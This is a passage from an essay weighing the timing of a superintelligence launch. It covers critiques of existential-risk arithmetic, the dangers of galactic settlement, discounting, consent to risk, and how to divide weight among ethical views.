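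If Thorstad is right, the argument from unused stars is also weaker. With a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity has about a 1 in 10⁹⁷ chance of lasting the 100,000 years that light takes to cross the Milky Way, so the expected loss of galaxies from delay is almost zero. The expected future is only about 450 years long, and reducing risk by one percentage point justifies about four and a half years of delay instead of 55 million. That rules out very long delays, but in the earlier illustration of launch timing the best wait is still 15 years, down from 23, even if the danger continues unchanged after the launch.

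### Errors in the arithmetic

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises a calculation that Bostrom published in 2013. Bostrom multiplied 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth by a reduction in risk of one millionth of a percentage point, which gives 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this is right only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the next billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million, and nobody alive now can control the risk 500 million years from now.

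Thorstad also objects to treating one danger as though there were no others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that a $250 billion programme to cut biological risk by 1 per cent would cost between 13 cents and $1,600 per year of life saved, depending on how likely such disasters are. When Thorstad sets the total existential risk at 20 per cent a century, the range becomes $50 to $625,000. If the programme helps only in this century, the range becomes $250 to $3.1 million. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

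The third mistake is to assume that the population will be large and stable. Standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below one billion.

These are good reasons to distrust claims that a dollar spent on existential risk does millions of times more good than one spent on malaria. They matter less for the timing of superintelligence, because a smaller population reduces the losses from delay and extinction equally, and the timing model already includes background risk.

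### Would settling the galaxy create new dangers?

Space settlement may even make the long-term future less secure. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) lists disasters that could destroy a galaxy-wide civilisation. One is a swarm of self-copying machines designed to kill. Another is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. JordanStone guesses there is a 50 per cent chance that vacuum decay is possible.

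More settlements mean more people who could start such a disaster, and one would be enough. If a billion star systems each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of starting one each year, the galaxy's yearly risk would be 0.1 per cent, and its chance of surviving 10,000 years would be less than one in 20,000. JordanStone wants a ban on interstellar travel until humanity has a system of government that can prevent such disasters everywhere, and suspects that this would require something close to a god.

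The calculation assumes that such weapons exist, that no defence works and that the risk per star system never falls to practically zero. Nobody knows whether any of this is true. Cosmic expansion would also eventually protect distant settlements, because after about 150 billion years even a disaster that spread at the speed of light couldn't leave the group of galaxies where it began.

But the possibility is a good reason to work out how to govern a galaxy before sending out ships that nobody can call back. That might require a superintelligence, and JordanStone suggests taking time for reflection before any expansion begins. A thousand years of reflection would reduce the 20 billion reachable galaxies by about 3,000, so to be worthwhile it would only have to improve the chance of long-term survival by about one in five million.

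### What if later benefits count for less?

Economists often discount later benefits, and studies of climate change commonly use rates of several per cent a year. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit 10,000 years from now shrinks by a factor of more than 10⁴³. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, so settling it would be worth practically nothing. If the volume that people settle grows with the cube of time, about 99 per cent of its discounted value comes in the first 1,000 years, before any ship has gone further than 1,000 light years.

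Discounting therefore makes the future count for much less, but it also makes speed much more important relative to safety. A year's delay loses about 1 per cent of the value of everything that follows the launch, so reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies only about one year of delay. In the earlier illustration, if life after the launch would be incomparably better than life today, the best wait falls from 23 years to about a month. If it would be only twice as good, the best wait is about six years, because people killed by the launch also lose the value of ordinary life.

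This is a real argument for speed, but it depends on impatience, and the rest of the universe adds almost nothing to it. It would be nearly as strong if there were only a few thousand stars. Thorstad notes that many philosophers can't see why a benefit should matter less merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one headache today would be worse than ten billion deaths in 10,000 years. Discounting because the future may never arrive is much easier to defend, but the timing model already accounts for that possibility by including background risk.

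### Effects nobody can predict

In the last part of Balfour's dialogue, the mugger warns Pascal that every act has some effect on the chance of extinction. If Pascal drives past an embassy on his way to a shop, he might crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that he could invent an equally silly story about going to a different shop, so the effects should cancel. The mugger answers that they are unlikely to cancel exactly, and that with stakes this large, the smallest difference determines what Pascal should do.

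The same problem affects the argument from unused stars, because a year's delay loses such a small fraction (k) of the future. If the delay changes humanity's chance of survival by more than two parts in ten billion, that change matters more than the galaxies lost. A delay would change who runs the AI companies, which governments are in power and which wars happen. Each of these could easily have a larger effect than that, and nobody can say whether most of them would raise or lower the chance of survival. We have better reason to expect that several years of testing would make a dangerous system safer, and this effect could be millions of times larger than k.

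Several cosmic arguments, such as those based on our being alone in the universe or on hidden attackers, can also support either speed or delay. Suppose someone gives such an argument a 51 per cent chance of favouring speed and a 49 per cent chance of favouring delay by the same amount. By expected value, they should give it 2 per cent of its full weight in favour of speed, which could still be enormous. But if they could easily have said 49 and 51 instead, that 2 per cent reflects their mood more than the evidence.

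The choice between SSA and SIA has a similar effect. In Tristan Cook's calculations, we almost certainly share the observable universe with other civilisations under SIA, but are probably alone under SSA. Someone who trusted both rules equally could average the results and put the probability that we are alone at 32 to 48 per cent, a range that neither rule supports. It is safer to look for conclusions that hold under both. One is that a year's delay probably loses less than 10⁻⁸ of the attainable future, whether or not rival civilisations are coming.

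### May anyone take this risk for everyone?

A company that launched superintelligence with a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone would cause about 80 million deaths on average. Drivers also impose small risks on other people, but pedestrians benefit from roads, the law limits how people drive, and injured people can claim compensation. If a launch went wrong, nobody would be left to compensate. Bostrom compared the launch to risky surgery, but a surgeon asks for the patient's consent first, and nobody could opt out of a launch.

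Waiting also imposes risks without consent. Someone who dies of cancer during a ten-year pause never agreed to the pause. If every person on Earth had a veto, both launching and waiting would be forbidden. A more reasonable requirement is that the decision go through institutions that answer to the people at risk, such as legislatures and treaties, rather than being made by a few executives alone.

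Consent also affects which benefits can justify the risk. A cure for ageing would help many of the people a launch endangers, so they might reasonably accept some danger in exchange. Settling distant galaxies would mostly benefit people who don't exist yet. On a view like Pummer's, those people have no complaint if they are never born, while anyone killed by a failed launch has a very strong one. Holders of the total view would reject this reasoning, since they count possible people equally. But they too should refuse to add a percentage point of extinction risk to save the 30 galaxies that a ten-year delay would lose.

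### Dividing weight among ethical views

Few people are certain which of these ethical views is right. One way to decide is to treat the uncertainty like any other and maximise expected value across the views. Beckstead and Thomas show that this leads straight back to fanaticism. If the views assign values u₁, u₂ and so on to an outcome, the combined value is

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … ,

where each α is a positive weight. If even one view puts no limit on value, the sum has no limit either. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that fanaticism is wrong would still have to act like a fanatic when the stakes were high enough.

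Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman avoid this by proposing that you follow whichever view you find most likely. But someone who was 40 per cent confident in one view and 30 per cent in each of two others would then follow the first, despite being 60 per cent confident that one of the others is right.

Another option is to give each view influence in proportion to its probability, like parties in a parliament. If the total view had a tenth of the seats, it would keep a tenth however many galaxies were at stake. Its members would lose almost nothing if settlement started a few decades later, and would gain a great deal from a safer launch. So they could support faster medical research for people who are old or ill now, in return for votes to delay superintelligence until the risk was lower.
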